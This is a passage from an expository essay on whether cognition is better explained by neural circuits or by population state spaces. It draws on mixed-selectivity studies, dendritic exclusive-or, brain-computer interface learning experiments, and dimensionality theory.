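Z adds a third axis to the state space and moves the "both" corner out of the plane of the other three. Another plane can then divide the space, with the two corners that require a response on one side and the remaining two on the other.

Z has mixed selectivity because it responds to a combination of tone and light, but not every mixture would help. If Z's rate were the sum of X's and Y's, the square would tilt in the larger space without bending, and the two pairs of corners would still share a centre. Z's response to the combination must differ from the sum of its responses to the separate signals. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity.

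The extra dimension makes more rules available. There are 16 ways to sort four situations into "respond" and "don't respond". A straight line in the original square can produce 14 of them, all except exclusive-or and its reverse. With Z, the downstream neuron can learn all 16 by changing its weights and threshold.

This is a proof about weighted sums, so it would hold even if scientists could record every neuron in a brain. But it doesn't show that cognition needs a population-level explanation. X, Y, Z and the downstream neuron form a circuit of four identified cells with connection weights of 1, 1 and −2, which is just the kind of explanation a Sherringtonian looks for. The proof rules out only a single layer of neurons that add up their inputs.

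Barack and Krakauer accept that small circuits can compute exclusive-or, but they object that the solution doesn't scale, because each such rule would need a dedicated circuit and the brain would become a giant look-up table. Even ten situations can be sorted into two groups in 1,024 ways. If a population's mixed responses are varied enough to spread those ten situations across nine independent directions, one downstream neuron can learn any of the 1,024 rules while the population stays as it is.

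However, ten neurons that each fired in just one of the situations would make the same rules available. A Sherringtonian can therefore avoid the look-up table of circuits by positing one cell for each situation. The number of cells required doubles with each added yes-or-no variable, so twenty variables would require more than a million. A mixed population with fewer than a million cells couldn't make every rule available, but it could make many of them available without reserving a cell for each combination. The case for populations therefore depends on how many combinations a brain has to handle and whether its neurons are mixed.

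### Exclusive-or inside one neuron

The proof assumes that a neuron adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, but real neurons can do more. Barack and Krakauer themselves describe a hypothetical cell that receives one input with a weight of +1 and another with a weight of −1, and fires if the absolute value of the total exceeds ½. The cell fires when either input arrives alone but not when both arrive together, because they cancel.

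*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik et al., 2020) reports a biological mechanism that could have a similar effect. The researchers studied slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours, placing one electrode in each neuron's cell body and another in a dendrite, one of the branches that receive input. The dendrites produced their own electrical spikes, driven by calcium. These spikes were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrank as the input grew stronger. In one neuron, currents of 260 and 275 picoamps into the dendrite made the cell body fire, while weaker and stronger currents did not.

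If two inputs can each trigger such a spike, the spike should be weaker when they arrive together. Gidon and colleagues showed this in a computer model based on their recordings, with two groups of 25 synapses on the same part of a dendrite. Either group alone produced a large spike there, but both together produced a much smaller one.

The evidence has two gaps. The exclusive-or result came from the model, not from a neuron receiving natural input in a working brain. It also took place in a dendritic branch, and activity there doesn't always reach the rest of the cell. In 20 of the 37 neurons that Gidon and colleagues classified, the dendritic spikes did not make the cell body fire. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review, describes the cell body in Gidon and colleagues' scheme as more like an "or" gate, which fires when one or more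 inputs are present.

*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) addressed the second gap by simulating three human neurons. The simulated cell body fired when either of two groups of synapses was active, but not when both were. The combined input held the dendrite's voltage too high for it to produce full spikes. The neurons behaved this way whether the synapses were close together or scattered over several branches, but not when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant.

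So exclusive-or doesn't require a network, though nobody has shown that brains rely on single neurons to solve such problems. Population recordings reveal little of what happens in a neuron's branches, so if a neuron computed exclusive-or internally, the recording would show a cell with mixed selectivity but not where the mixing took place.

### A memory task and its errors

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, investigated whether real neurons are mixed and whether the mixing matters for behaviour. They studied the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in planning and short-term memory.

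They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Each picture appeared for half a second, followed by a one-second delay. On some trials the monkey then saw a second pair and reported whether it matched the first. On others it saw three pictures and had to pick out the original two in the right order. Throughout the second delay, the monkey therefore had to keep track of both pictures, their order and the kind of test to expect.

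Many neurons responded to combinations of these variables in ways that looked disorderly. Rigotti and colleagues trained a decoder, a program that learns to identify the pictures or the kind of test from neurons' firing rates. It performed better than chance whether it used cells that responded to only one variable or cells that responded only to combinations. It could even identify an aspect of the task after the researchers removed individual cells' selectivity for that aspect.

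For example, a neuron might fire strongly for a picture of a car before a recall test and for a picture of a flower before a recognition test, and weakly for the other two combinations. Averaged across the pictures, it fires equally before both kinds of test, so it has no preference between them. But if other neurons indicate that the picture was a car, strong firing from this neuron means that a recall test is coming.

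Rigotti and colleagues then estimated the dimensionality of the activity. They counted how many ways of sorting the task's conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn to a set accuracy, rather than how many directions capture most of the variation. In the tone-and-light example, adding neuron Z to X and Y raises the number of learnable sortings from 14 to 16. This number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they used its logarithm as their estimate.

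Dimensionality was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The difference remained when the researchers removed the part of each neuron's response that came from adding separate effects, but disappeared when they removed the nonlinear mixing. Barack and Krakauer regard this as a model example of population-level explanation. On error trials the population could distinguish fewer combinations, which helps explain why the monkeys chose wrongly.

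*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports similar evidence from mice performing a navigation task in which the correct turn depended on a combination of two visual cues, as in exclusive-or. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried on average 86 per cent less information about the combination on error trials than on correct ones. Two visual areas showed smaller drops.

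Recording only a small sample of neurons would not by itself explain the difference between correct and error trials, because both came from the same animals and the same instruments. But both findings are correlations. A lapse of attention could separately flatten the population's activity and cause a mistake. The mouse study makes a general loss of engagement a less likely explanation, because errors were scattered among correct trials and the mice completed both kinds of trial at a similar speed.

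A Sherringtonian can accept all of this. The mouse result is a measurement of information per cell, and the monkey result depends on neurons that respond to particular combinations. Neither shows how those responses arise or which downstream neurons use them. If a dozen well-connected cells with mixed selectivity determined the choice, the population's dimensionality might still fall whenever those cells and their neighbours failed.

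### Meaning and the number of circuits

Barack and Krakauer's more philosophical argument is about how a brain could represent a meaning. They think the Sherringtonian view can assign meanings only to the individual nodes in a network.

If each node has one meaning, the number of nodes and circuits grows very quickly. A person might wave to say hello or to call for help, and the movement could be identical. Barack and Krakauer argue that each wave would need its own pathway from meaning to movement because the causes differ in meaning, and that every other reason for every other action would need one too. If a node has several meanings, with one range of firing rates meaning "bear" and the next meaning "briar", fewer nodes are enough, but they doubt that the rest of the brain could easily use such a code.

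The single-neuron view also has trouble explaining whole thoughts. One neuron could stand for the thought that snow is white, but the brain would then need a separate neuron for every thought. Alternatively, one neuron could stand for "snow", another for "white" and a third for the link between them, but if only single neurons carry meaning, nothing in the brain would represent the whole thought. Barack and Krakauer find this wildly implausible, because the meaning of a sentence goes beyond the meanings of its words.

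The argument about waving is weaker than it seems because pathways can share parts. Neurons involved in greeting and neurons involved in calling for help could both connect to one circuit that moves the arm. Each new reason to wave would then need some new connections but not a new arm circuit.

The argument about whole thoughts depends on the premise that only single nodes can carry meaning, which Sherringtonians can reject. Barack and Krakauer themselves accept that, on the Sherringtonian view, a code can be spread over many neurons as long as each neuron has a definite role. A group of identified neurons could then represent a thought that none of them represents alone. Similarly, no letter in a printed sentence carries a share of the sentence's meaning, but that meaning depends on which letters appear and in what order.

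The Hopfieldian view hasn't explained how concepts combine into whole thoughts either. A state space can have one region for snow and another for white things, but the view still has to explain how these combine into the claim that snow is white, and how "the dog bit the man" stays distinct from "the man bit the dog". Barack and Krakauer say the field needs a new theory of what the operations in these spaces are and how they relate to the problems an animal faces.

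This argument does not depend on what anyone can record. If the premise about single nodes were correct, a complete wiring diagram would still not explain thought, and the measurement-limits argument would be irrelevant. But Sherringtonians are free to reject that premise, so it can't establish these conclusions.

Barack and Krakauer also argue that their view is better because it covers more systems. Any system that works by passing signals from neuron to neuron can also be described as a point moving through a state space, but some systems might have no neuron-by-neuron description that explains what they do. Because state spaces are so general, a successful state-space description is weak evidence about how a brain is organised. Such a description would be available whether or not the brain works by passing signals from neuron to neuron.

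### The same trajectory from different neurons

In the standard circuit account of the dot-watching task, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area add up evidence about the direction of motion. Barack and Krakauer point out that many neurons there show no such build-up individually, although it appears when researchers combine their activity. They also rely on the claim that a trajectory stays the same whichever neurons one samples. If so, the identities and connections of particular neurons can't explain cognition at the first level.

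Hopfieldians also explain neurons with very specific responses at the population level, including grid cells, which seem to have a clear function individually. Artificial networks trained to keep track of their position can develop grid cells without anyone building them in. On the Hopfieldian view, the population learns a space suited to the problem, and the grid cells are a by-product.

The sampling argument treats analysing a different set of neurons, which changes only the data, as equivalent to removing the original set, which would change the brain. Suppose that 300 neurons all track an animal's heading, but ten of them generate the signal and the other 290 copy it. The activity of almost any 50 of the 300 will trace the same ring. Yet destroying the ten would abolish the ring, while destroying 50 of the others would barely affect it.

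Population activity can predict a choice between behaviours better than any single neuron, even when one neuron can influence that choice. Urai and colleagues describe recordings of about 150 neurons in a leech's isolated nervous system, which can produce the signals for swimming or crawling. Researchers found a direction in state space along which the population's activity predicted the choice earlier than any single neuron did. Among the cells that contributed strongly to this direction, they then found one that could bias the choice towards crawling when they stimulated it.

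Invariance to sampling is also a convenient idea for scientists with sparse samples, but it has some basis. Mathematical results on random projection give conditions under which a small sample of neurons preserves the shape of a trajectory. Those conditions concern the shape of the activity and how evenly neurons share in it, and a brain controlled by ten crucial cells could still meet them. Finding the same trajectory in two samples is therefore good evidence that sampling has distorted the description little, but very weak evidence about whether the brain's function depends on which neurons do what.

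### Asking monkeys to leave the manifold

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested whether a manifold limits what a brain can do or only describes what it did during the recording. In *Neural constraints on learning*, they rewarded monkeys for producing activity off the manifold.

Two monkeys controlled a cursor on a screen through a brain–computer interface, which turns neural activity directly into movement. Electrodes in the primary motor cortex supplied 85 to 91 signals, each a count of the spikes near one electrode. Every 45 milliseconds, the computer reduced these signals to ten numbers that described the main patterns in which they rose and fell together, then converted those numbers into the cursor's horizontal and vertical speeds. The ten patterns defined the manifold, which the team measured again each day. With a mapping designed to feel natural, the monkeys could usually reach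 any of eight targets in about a second.

The team then changed the mapping without warning, in one of two ways. A change within the manifold shuffled the ten numbers before the computer turned them into speeds. The monkey could regain control with its usual patterns of activity, but it had to learn which way each pattern now moved the cursor. A change outside the manifold shuffled the electrode signals before the computer reduced them to ten numbers. To regain full control, the monkey had to make the signals rise and fall together in new combinations.

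The difference is easier to picture with the ring of three neurons from the beginning, where the rates of A, B and C always add up to 30. If an interface moved the cursor according to the position on the ring, and someone rotated the mapping by 90 degrees, the animal could adapt by choosing different positions. If the cursor instead moved only when the total rose above 30, no familiar pattern would move it. The changes in the experiment were less extreme, and the monkeys kept some control of the cursor under both kinds of change.

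The monkeys had several hundred trials to learn each new mapping. The researchers scored their progress on a scale where 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant a full return to their earlier performance. They analysed 42 sessions with changes within the manifold and 54 with changes outside it. The monkeys learned the changes within the manifold much better. Sadtler and colleagues calculate that if both kinds were equally easy to learn, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million for one monkey and less than once in a thousand for the other.

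After changes within the manifold, the monkeys briefly struggled when the original mapping returned, which suggests they had learned something they now had to undo. They did not struggle after changes outside the manifold. The team also checked that the two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first and that both required individual signals to change their preferred directions by similar amounts. For one monkey, the team made the number of possible new mappings the same for both kinds. The monkeys' hands hardly moved in either case.

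This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed which patterns would earn a reward and predicted which changes the monkeys could master. The task also required patterns outside the usual low-dimensional set, and the monkeys largely failed to produce them. This counters a common suspicion, noted in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, that activity might look low-dimensional only because most experiments set simple tasks that require nothing else.

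The design also avoids part of the sampling problem. About 90 signals are a tiny sample of the motor cortex, but the researchers recorded every signal that directly controlled the cursor. They didn't need to know which cells they were recording, and an electrode's signal could combine the activity of several neurons. A population-level description built from these data still predicted what the animals could learn.

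The limit applied over hours, and Sadtler and colleagues suggest that practice over several days might expand or turn the manifold. The limit also doesn't explain why some mappings within the manifold proved harder than others. A later analysis of the recordings from these two monkeys and a third suggests that the animals learned successfully by attaching activity patterns they already had to different intended movements, rather than by inventing new patterns.

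A Sherringtonian could reply that the wiring explains the manifold. If two neurons receive input from the same source, their activity will tend to rise and fall together, and an afternoon of practice will not separate them. Sadtler and colleagues themselves say that the manifold presumably reflects constraints from the underlying circuitry. On this reading, they observed the effects of a circuit they had not identified. The limit might even lie outside the motor cortex. If a monkey steers the cursor by imagining a few familiar arm movements, the commands that reach the motor cortex could restrict activity there, whatever the connections within it.

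Barack and Krakauer can accept that wiring shapes the manifold and treat wiring as a second-level explainer, like the throw that gave the ball its speed. Sherringtonians can instead treat wiring as the first-level explainer and the manifold as a summary of what the wiring allows. Both readings predict that the monkeys would struggle outside the manifold, so the experiment can't show which is right.

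Measurements of the connections could help to decide. A circuit model might predict which mappings within the manifold would be hard, or which connections would have to change before a monkey could produce activity outside it. The wiring would then explain something that the manifold doesn't. Langdon and colleagues say that it is still hard to find the structure in the connections that corresponds to a manifold, although researchers have made progress in a few cases, such as the fly's heading circuit. *Unifying neural population dynamics, manifold geometry, and circuit structure* (Manoogian, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes newer mathematical methods for linking manifolds to circuits. Sadtler and colleagues had no map of the connections among the neurons they recorded, so nobody can say whether a wiring diagram would have predicted the monkeys' failures better than the manifold did.

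## The case that the level of explanation follows from what people want to understand

On a third view of population-level explanation, people would look for population descriptions even with perfect data, because they can't understand a complete list of neurons and connections. Sadtler and colleagues lacked a map of the strength of every connection in a monkey's motor cortex. If each of the area's 50 million or so neurons had a thousand connections, that map would have 50 billion entries. Nobody could read it, let alone use it to see why a monkey finds some mappings hard to learn.

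### Feynman's criterion

This view depends on what counts as understanding. Gao and Ganguli take their account from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a physical theory if we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For example, the Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and solving them usually takes a computer. But an engineer can say without solving them that water speeds up where a pipe narrows.

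*Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) traces the same idea to the physicist Werner Heisenberg. In the philosopher Henk de Regt's later version, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. An oracle that predicted every observation perfectly would fail this test, because nobody could grasp how it reached its predictions.

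The ring of neurons passes this test, because we can work out how the animal's sense of direction should drift in the dark without simulating any spikes. If every position on the ring is equally stable in the version of A, B and C that can hold a heading in the dark, a random fluctuation that pushes the activity off the ring will fade, but one that pushes it along the ring will persist. The animal's sense of direction should therefore drift. If the fluctuations are independent, its typical error should roughly double when it spends four times as long in the dark.

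The exclusive-or circuit from the previous section also meets Feynman's criterion. If neuron Z dies, the animal will start responding when the tone and light come together, because nothing will cancel the other two signals. The criterion therefore favours descriptions short enough to reason with, and these need not be about populations. We can reason cell by cell about a circuit of four cells, but not about one of 50 million.

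Gao and Ganguli want a hierarchy of models with different amounts of detail, each able to predict some aspect of behaviour. Comparing these models would show which details matter for a given behaviour. Gao and Ganguli also give a reason, unrelated to human limits, for leaving out detail. In models of the circuits that produce rhythmic movements, cells with very different electrical properties can yield similar behaviour, so a complete description of one animal might not fit the next. Even a reader with unlimited memory would have to drop some details to find what the two animals have in common.

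### Simplifying the motor cortex

Chirimuuta argues that predictive accuracy and understanding no longer go together in research on decoders, the programs that turn activity in motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic limb. The oldest decoder is the population vector, the sum of arrows described earlier. It wrongly assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly across the neurons, but it is easy to see which way a given set of arrows will move the cursor.

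Later decoders also used a prediction of where the movement was heading. More recently, researchers trained an artificial network to convert neural activity into movement, and it outperformed the best of these decoders in speed and accuracy. But they could not say in words how a neuron's firing related to the speed of the intended movement. Chirimuuta thinks the network would still be harder to understand than the older decoders even if someone wrote out its equations, because they would be nonlinear and have many more terms.

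These networks were mathematical tools and were not designed to copy the wiring of the cortex. They show that an accurate predictor can be hard to understand, but not that an accurate circuit diagram must be.

In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta (2024) extends the argument to population descriptions. Researchers who record 100 neurons reduce the data to about ten dimensions partly because nobody can visualise 100 dimensions. Chirimuuta warns them against assuming that the brain performs the same reduction. In one analysis of motor cortex, 12 dimensions accounted for about 75 per cent of the variance, and nobody knows how much of the rest was noise and how much mattered to the task.

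Personality tests have a similar problem. A test might merge cleverness and quick-wittedness into one trait because they usually go together. This may matter little to a psychologist surveying thousands of people, but the test will misdescribe someone who is clever but slow.

Neuroscientists have also simplified the brain into reflexes and into single neurons with fixed preferences, so the desire for simplicity doesn't explain why they chose populations. In motor cortex, the link between a neuron's firing and the direction of movement proved unstable even from one trial to the next. Chirimuuta (2024), in *From the Reflex Machine to the Changeable Brain*, suggests this is part of why researchers looked for something stable in the population instead.

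Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, objects that this account makes scientific frameworks too fixed and separate. For instance, neuroscientists now combine two approaches by describing movement through a state space as a computation. Burnston also thinks Chirimuuta too readily assumes that artificial networks are unintelligible, even though researchers have often tried to break them down into simpler parts.

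### Starting from behaviour or from cells

Zednik, in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes two research strategies that run into different problems. A top-down strategy starts with what an animal or person does, looks for an algorithm that would produce it, and then looks for neurons that could carry out the algorithm. Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, though researchers can sometimes narrow the choice. In one study of how people sort things into categories, only one of three candidate algorithms reproduced the effect of the order in which people saw the examples. But deciding which neurons implement an algorithm often involves guesswork.

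A bottom-up strategy starts with measurements of the brain and builds models that reproduce behaviour. The danger is that a faithful model will be as hard to understand as the brain.

Zednik's example of the bottom-up strategy is a study of how the worm *C. elegans* steers towards a chemical. Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer started with a complete map of the worm's 302 neurons and kept only those most likely to matter. They put this smaller network in a simulated body and used artificial evolution to set the values the map lacked. In later work with a colleague, they proposed that some of the neurons act as gates, which let information about the chemical influence the motor neurons only at certain moments.

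Even with a complete wiring map of a tiny nervous system, researchers simplified the system before explaining it. But they reduced it to a smaller set of identified cells and explained it at the circuit level rather than the population level.

*Top-down and bottom-up neuroscience* (Rosas, Luppi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms for research cultures that disagree about what counts as progress. Researchers in the bottom-up culture want solid answers and will narrow a question to get them. Eric Kandel, for example, studied memory by repeatedly prodding a sea slug and measuring how it got used to the touch. Researchers in the top-down culture prefer to tackle the big question directly, even if the first answers are rough. The paper compares bottom-up work to shots that cluster tightly away from a target, and top-down work to shots that scatter widely around it.

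These cultures don't correspond neatly to the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views. The experiment in which monkeys moved a cursor was tightly controlled, as the bottom-up culture prefers, but it led to a population-level explanation. The comment still suggests that better data might not end the dispute, because two scientists with the same complete recording could disagree about which question to ask of it. Rosas and colleagues recommend that scientists build computational models together, since they would have to decide which details are necessary and could then test that decision.

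### Pressure and molecules

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and no one could follow them all. But physicists can explain the pressure of a gas from its molecules in a few lines.

Imagine a molecule of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L. If its speed towards one wall is u, it hits that wall once every 2L/u seconds. Each hit reverses its motion and delivers momentum of 2mu, so its average force on the wall is mu²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives its contribution to the pressure, mu²/V, where V is the volume of the box. For N molecules moving equally in all three directions, u² averages a third of the mean squared speed, ⟨v²⟩, so the total pressure is:

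P = Nm⟨v²⟩ / 3V

If we halve the volume and keep the temperature the same, the mean squared speed won't change and the pressure will double. This satisfies Feynman's criterion. The formula also shows that the pressure depends on the molecules' number, mass and mean squared speed, but not on which molecule is where. A person who could track every molecule would still have reason to use the formula.

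The comparison with neurons fails in several ways. Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so swapping the speeds of two of them doesn't change the pressure, but swapping the connections of two neurons might make the animal turn left instead of right. Averages are also less reliable in small groups, because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of units. The variation is less than one part in 100 billion for the litre of air, but would be about 6 per cent for 302 independent, identical neurons.

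Most importantly, physicists can derive a gas's pressure from its molecules, so they know when the formula will fail, such as when the gas is so dense that its molecules attract each other noticeably. Neuroscientists can rarely derive a manifold from the connections between neurons. The gas formula also relies on an idealisation, that molecules lose no energy when they hit the walls. Chirimuuta says it is still an open question whether idealisations in neuroscience will prove as useful as those in physics.

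### If the measurements were complete

According to the measurement-limits argument, neuroscientists would turn to circuit-level explanations of cognition if they could record every neuron in a brain and measure every connection. On the Hopfieldian view, population spaces would still be the best explanation, even for someone who could keep every neuron in mind.

If the level of explanation follows from what people want to understand, researchers would keep simplifying even with complete data, and how they simplified would depend on their question and the size of the system. Given equally complete data, they should refer to individual cells more often when explaining a system of a few hundred neurons, and to populations more often when explaining one of millions. The measurement-limits argument gives no reason to expect this difference.

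Gao and Ganguli also imagined complete measurement, and pointed out that researchers already had it for artificial networks. Researchers knew every connection in a network and all the data it had been trained on, yet in 2015 they still lacked a meaningful understanding of how it worked. This counts against the idea that data alone would be enough, but the lack of understanding may have reflected a lack of good methods at the time rather than a permanent limit on what people can grasp.

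A reader without human limits should need simple descriptions less. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* makes this point about AI models, which can hold far more information than a person and so don't have to compress what they learn into a short theory. But the essay also describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces between them, the forces it inferred implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data.

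One model's failure suggests that short theories have an advantage besides being easy for people to hold in mind, because a single law can apply to cases that a patchwork of rules doesn't cover. But one failure doesn't show that machines always need short theories.

### Leaving out the causes

A description may be simple because it omits the causes. In the early twentieth century, many physiologists believed they could break all behaviour down into reflexes. Sherrington isolated reflexes by studying animals whose cortex or whole head he had removed. But in his experiments, the patch of skin that triggered a reflex could shift with the animal's posture, so reflexes were not the fixed units they were supposed to be.

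Reflex theory does well on Feynman's criterion, since a list of reflexes makes it easy to say what an animal will do, but the theory was wrong about animals. The criterion tests whether people can reason with a theory, so a false theory can pass. The mathematician John von Neumann made the related point that the success of an influential 1943 model, which reduced neurons to simple logical switches, did not show that the functions it left out were inessential.

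When Chirimuuta presented the case of reflex theory, the philosopher Oron Shagrir replied that scientists must simplify, and that the theory's failure discredits only one simplification. Chirimuuta agreed, but said that methods borrowed from physics may lead scientists to underestimate how many factors matter in a brain.

In the work on decoders, Chirimuuta also argues that a model doesn't have to be true to provide understanding, since an exact copy of the brain would be no easier to understand than the brain. Researchers kept using the population vector after experiments had contradicted its assumptions. But it works partly because the animal's brain adapts to the decoder's errors, so its success is poor evidence that it explains how the motor cortex normally controls an arm.

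### Different questions about the same neurons

How much detail people need also depends on what they want to do. In the earlier example of 300 neurons that track an animal's heading, ten generate the signal and 290 copy it. To predict which way the animal thinks it is facing, we could use almost any 50 of them and ignore their connections. To repair the system after an injury, we would need to know which ten generate the signal. To make the animal think it had turned 30 degrees, we might also need to know how strongly those ten excite or inhibit each other.

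All three tasks concern the same brain, but even complete data wouldn't make one level of detail right for all of them. Chirimuuta says that when someone calls a detail irrelevant, we should ask "to whom?" and "for what purposes?" For example, a sunbather can ignore differences between the grasses in a lawn that would matter to the groundskeeper of a sports stadium.

In medicine, people have reasons to want both predictive and explanatory models. Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, would rather have a model that predicts who will get dementia than one that explains why. That preference makes sense for planning care, but someone trying to prevent the disease needs to know what to change.

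This dependence on the question supports the general claim that people's aims set the level of explanation, but it weakens the claim that those aims lead to population-level explanation. Chirimuuta says in *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things* that scientists idealise to isolate the causal relationships most relevant to manipulation and control. For many kinds of control, those relationships will be connections between particular cells.

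The third view also risks explaining too much. We can say after the fact that researchers who described a population wanted an overview and that those who described a circuit wanted control. The view is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which questions call for which level.

People's aims also can't explain why a simple description succeeds. Sadtler and colleagues may have reduced their signals to ten patterns because they wanted a simple description, but that doesn't explain why the monkeys struggled to produce activity outside those patterns.

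## What a small sample of neurons can and cannot reveal

Neuroscientists find low-dimensional activity almost everywhere they look for it. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) compiled results from 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, covering smell, vision, memory, decisions and movement. In each experiment, 12 or fewer dimensions captured a large share of the variation in recordings of 20 to almost 1,000 neurons.

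Recorded activity might have few dimensions because the brain computes with few, because the recordings include too few neurons to reveal more, or because the tasks are too simple to produce complex activity. Theory and simulated networks can help distinguish these possibilities, because in a simulation the researcher knows what the unrecorded neurons are doing.

### How a simple task limits dimensionality

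Suppose a monkey takes 600 milliseconds to reach for a target. Its neurons' firing rates change gradually, so the population's activity at one moment resembles its activity shortly before. If the pattern of activity takes roughly 126 milliseconds to become clearly different, it has time to change fewer than five times during the reach. The trajectory of that activity through state space can therefore bend into only a few new directions, however many neurons the monkey has.

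Gao and Ganguli turned this idea into a measure called neuronal task complexity, or NTC. For each variable in a task, they divide its range by the distance over which activity stays similar. They then multiply these ratios together and scale the result by a constant. For a single reach that lasts a time T:

NTC = √(2/π) × T/τ

With the numbers above, this is 3.8. If the monkey reaches in every direction around a circle, the angle of the reach is another variable. It has a range of 2π radians, and activity stays similar over an angle Δ, which is roughly the range of directions to which a typical neuron responds. The formula becomes:

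NTC = (2/π) × (T/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ)

Gao and colleagues proved that the dimensionality of activity averaged over repeated trials can't exceed the NTC or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller. They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, (Σμ)²/Σμ², where each μ is the variation along one principal component. This ratio is 1 when all the variation lies in one direction, and it equals the number of neurons when activity varies equally in every direction. It is often close to the number of components that capture 80 per cent of the variation.

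They applied the theory to recordings from the motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex of two monkeys that reached for eight targets.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| τ (milliseconds) | 126 | 146 |
| Δ (radians) | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

If the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, a recording of every neuron in these areas would still have fewer than 11 dimensions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the activity was about as complex as the task and the smoothness of the activity allowed. That is slightly generous, since 4.6 is just over half of 8.6. But when they analysed shorter stretches of the reaches, dimensionality rose in step with the NTC, and discarding up to two thirds of monkey H's neurons barely changed the dimensionality.

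Low dimensionality therefore reveals something about a circuit only when it is well below both the number of neurons and the NTC. Gao and colleagues simulated a network of 400 neurons that meets this standard. Signals pass along a hidden chain of activity patterns and grow at each step, so the patterns near the end dominate. The network's NTC was 102, but its wiring limited its activity to 40 dimensions.

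This weakens one argument for the Hopfieldian view. Low-dimensional activity during a simple reach doesn't show that the motor cortex computes with few dimensions, because any activity that smooth would have looked low-dimensional in that task. The result doesn't support the measurement-limits argument either, because recording more neurons would not have changed it. To find more dimensions, the experimenters would have needed a harder task. For reaches in three dimensions, Gao and colleagues estimate an NTC of about 25.

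The limit depends on the brain as well as the task, because the brain affects τ and Δ. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli says that dimensionality reflects both how complex the task is and how the brain encodes it. The limit also applies only to averages over a repeated task. *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, by Manley, Demas and colleagues, reports that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons in cortex-wide recordings from mice.

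### Patterns that smoothness and drift create

Independent neurons can produce low-dimensional activity. Gao and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons whose firing rates each followed an independent random curve, smooth enough to give an NTC of 26. The measured dimensionality was also 26, less than 3 per cent of the possible maximum.

A slow instrument makes activity look smoother than it is. If calcium imaging stretched τ from 126 to 300 milliseconds in the reaching task, the limit for a single reach would fall from 3.8 dimensions to 1.6. Such smoothing may partly explain why longer time steps lowered the dimensionality of the sea slug recording described earlier.

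Slow drift can have an even larger effect. Suppose that each of a thousand neurons changes its firing rate by a small random step every second for an hour, independently of the others. In a principal component analysis, the first component would account for about 61 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 83 per cent. The share of the kth component is 6/(π²k²), and the participation ratio is about 2.5, whether there are a thousand neurons or a million. A plot of the first two components would show a smooth arc that a reader could easily mistake for a meaningful trajectory.

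The arc appears because each neuron's activity makes only a few large swings in an hour, so the activity of many pairs rises or falls together by chance.

Researchers in other fields know this problem. *Changes in Aperiodic (1/f Slope) Activity During a Picture‐Word Interference Task*, a study of scalp electrical activity, notes that principal component analysis tends to produce smooth, drawn-out components when successive readings are closely related. *Acoustic-Emergent Phonology in the Amplitude Envelope of Child-Directed Speech* points out that the method assumes independent observations, which successive moments of a recording may not be. It also cites an argument that this does little harm if the aim is to describe the data rather than draw inferences from them. Dependence between successive moments therefore matters much more for Humphries's strong principle, which is an inference about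 the brain, than for the weak principle, which needs only a description.

Neuroscientists can guard against these errors by presenting the conditions of a task in random order and averaging over many trials, which mostly cancels out drift that differs between trials. They can also compare a recording with artificial data that are equally smooth but have no coordination between neurons. The manifold in Sadtler and colleagues' cursor experiment is unlikely to be an artefact of this kind, because patterns created by independent drift would not have predicted which mappings the monkeys could learn.

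### Why a small sample can preserve a shape

Even if a recording gives the right number of dimensions, it might distort the shape of the trajectory. Recording only some of the neurons is like looking at the trajectory's shadow. If we record only A and B from the three-neuron ring, the circle becomes an ellipse. Some distances change, but each heading still has its own point, and neighbouring headings stay next to each other.

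Mathematicians call this a random projection if the shadow falls in a random direction. *Random projections of random manifolds* (Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli, 2016) describes the best-known result about such projections, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Suppose we project P points onto M random directions and want to preserve the distance between every pair of points to within a fraction ε. An M proportional to (log P)/ε² is enough, however many dimensions the points had originally.

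The distance between two patterns of activity depends on how much each neuron's firing rate differs between them, summed over all the neurons. A random sample of neurons can estimate that sum, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of a country. The estimate's accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Halving the error takes four times the sample, which is why ε is squared. The logarithm appears because the chance of badly misjudging any one distance falls exponentially as the sample grows, so a few more measurements can keep the estimates accurate for many more distances.

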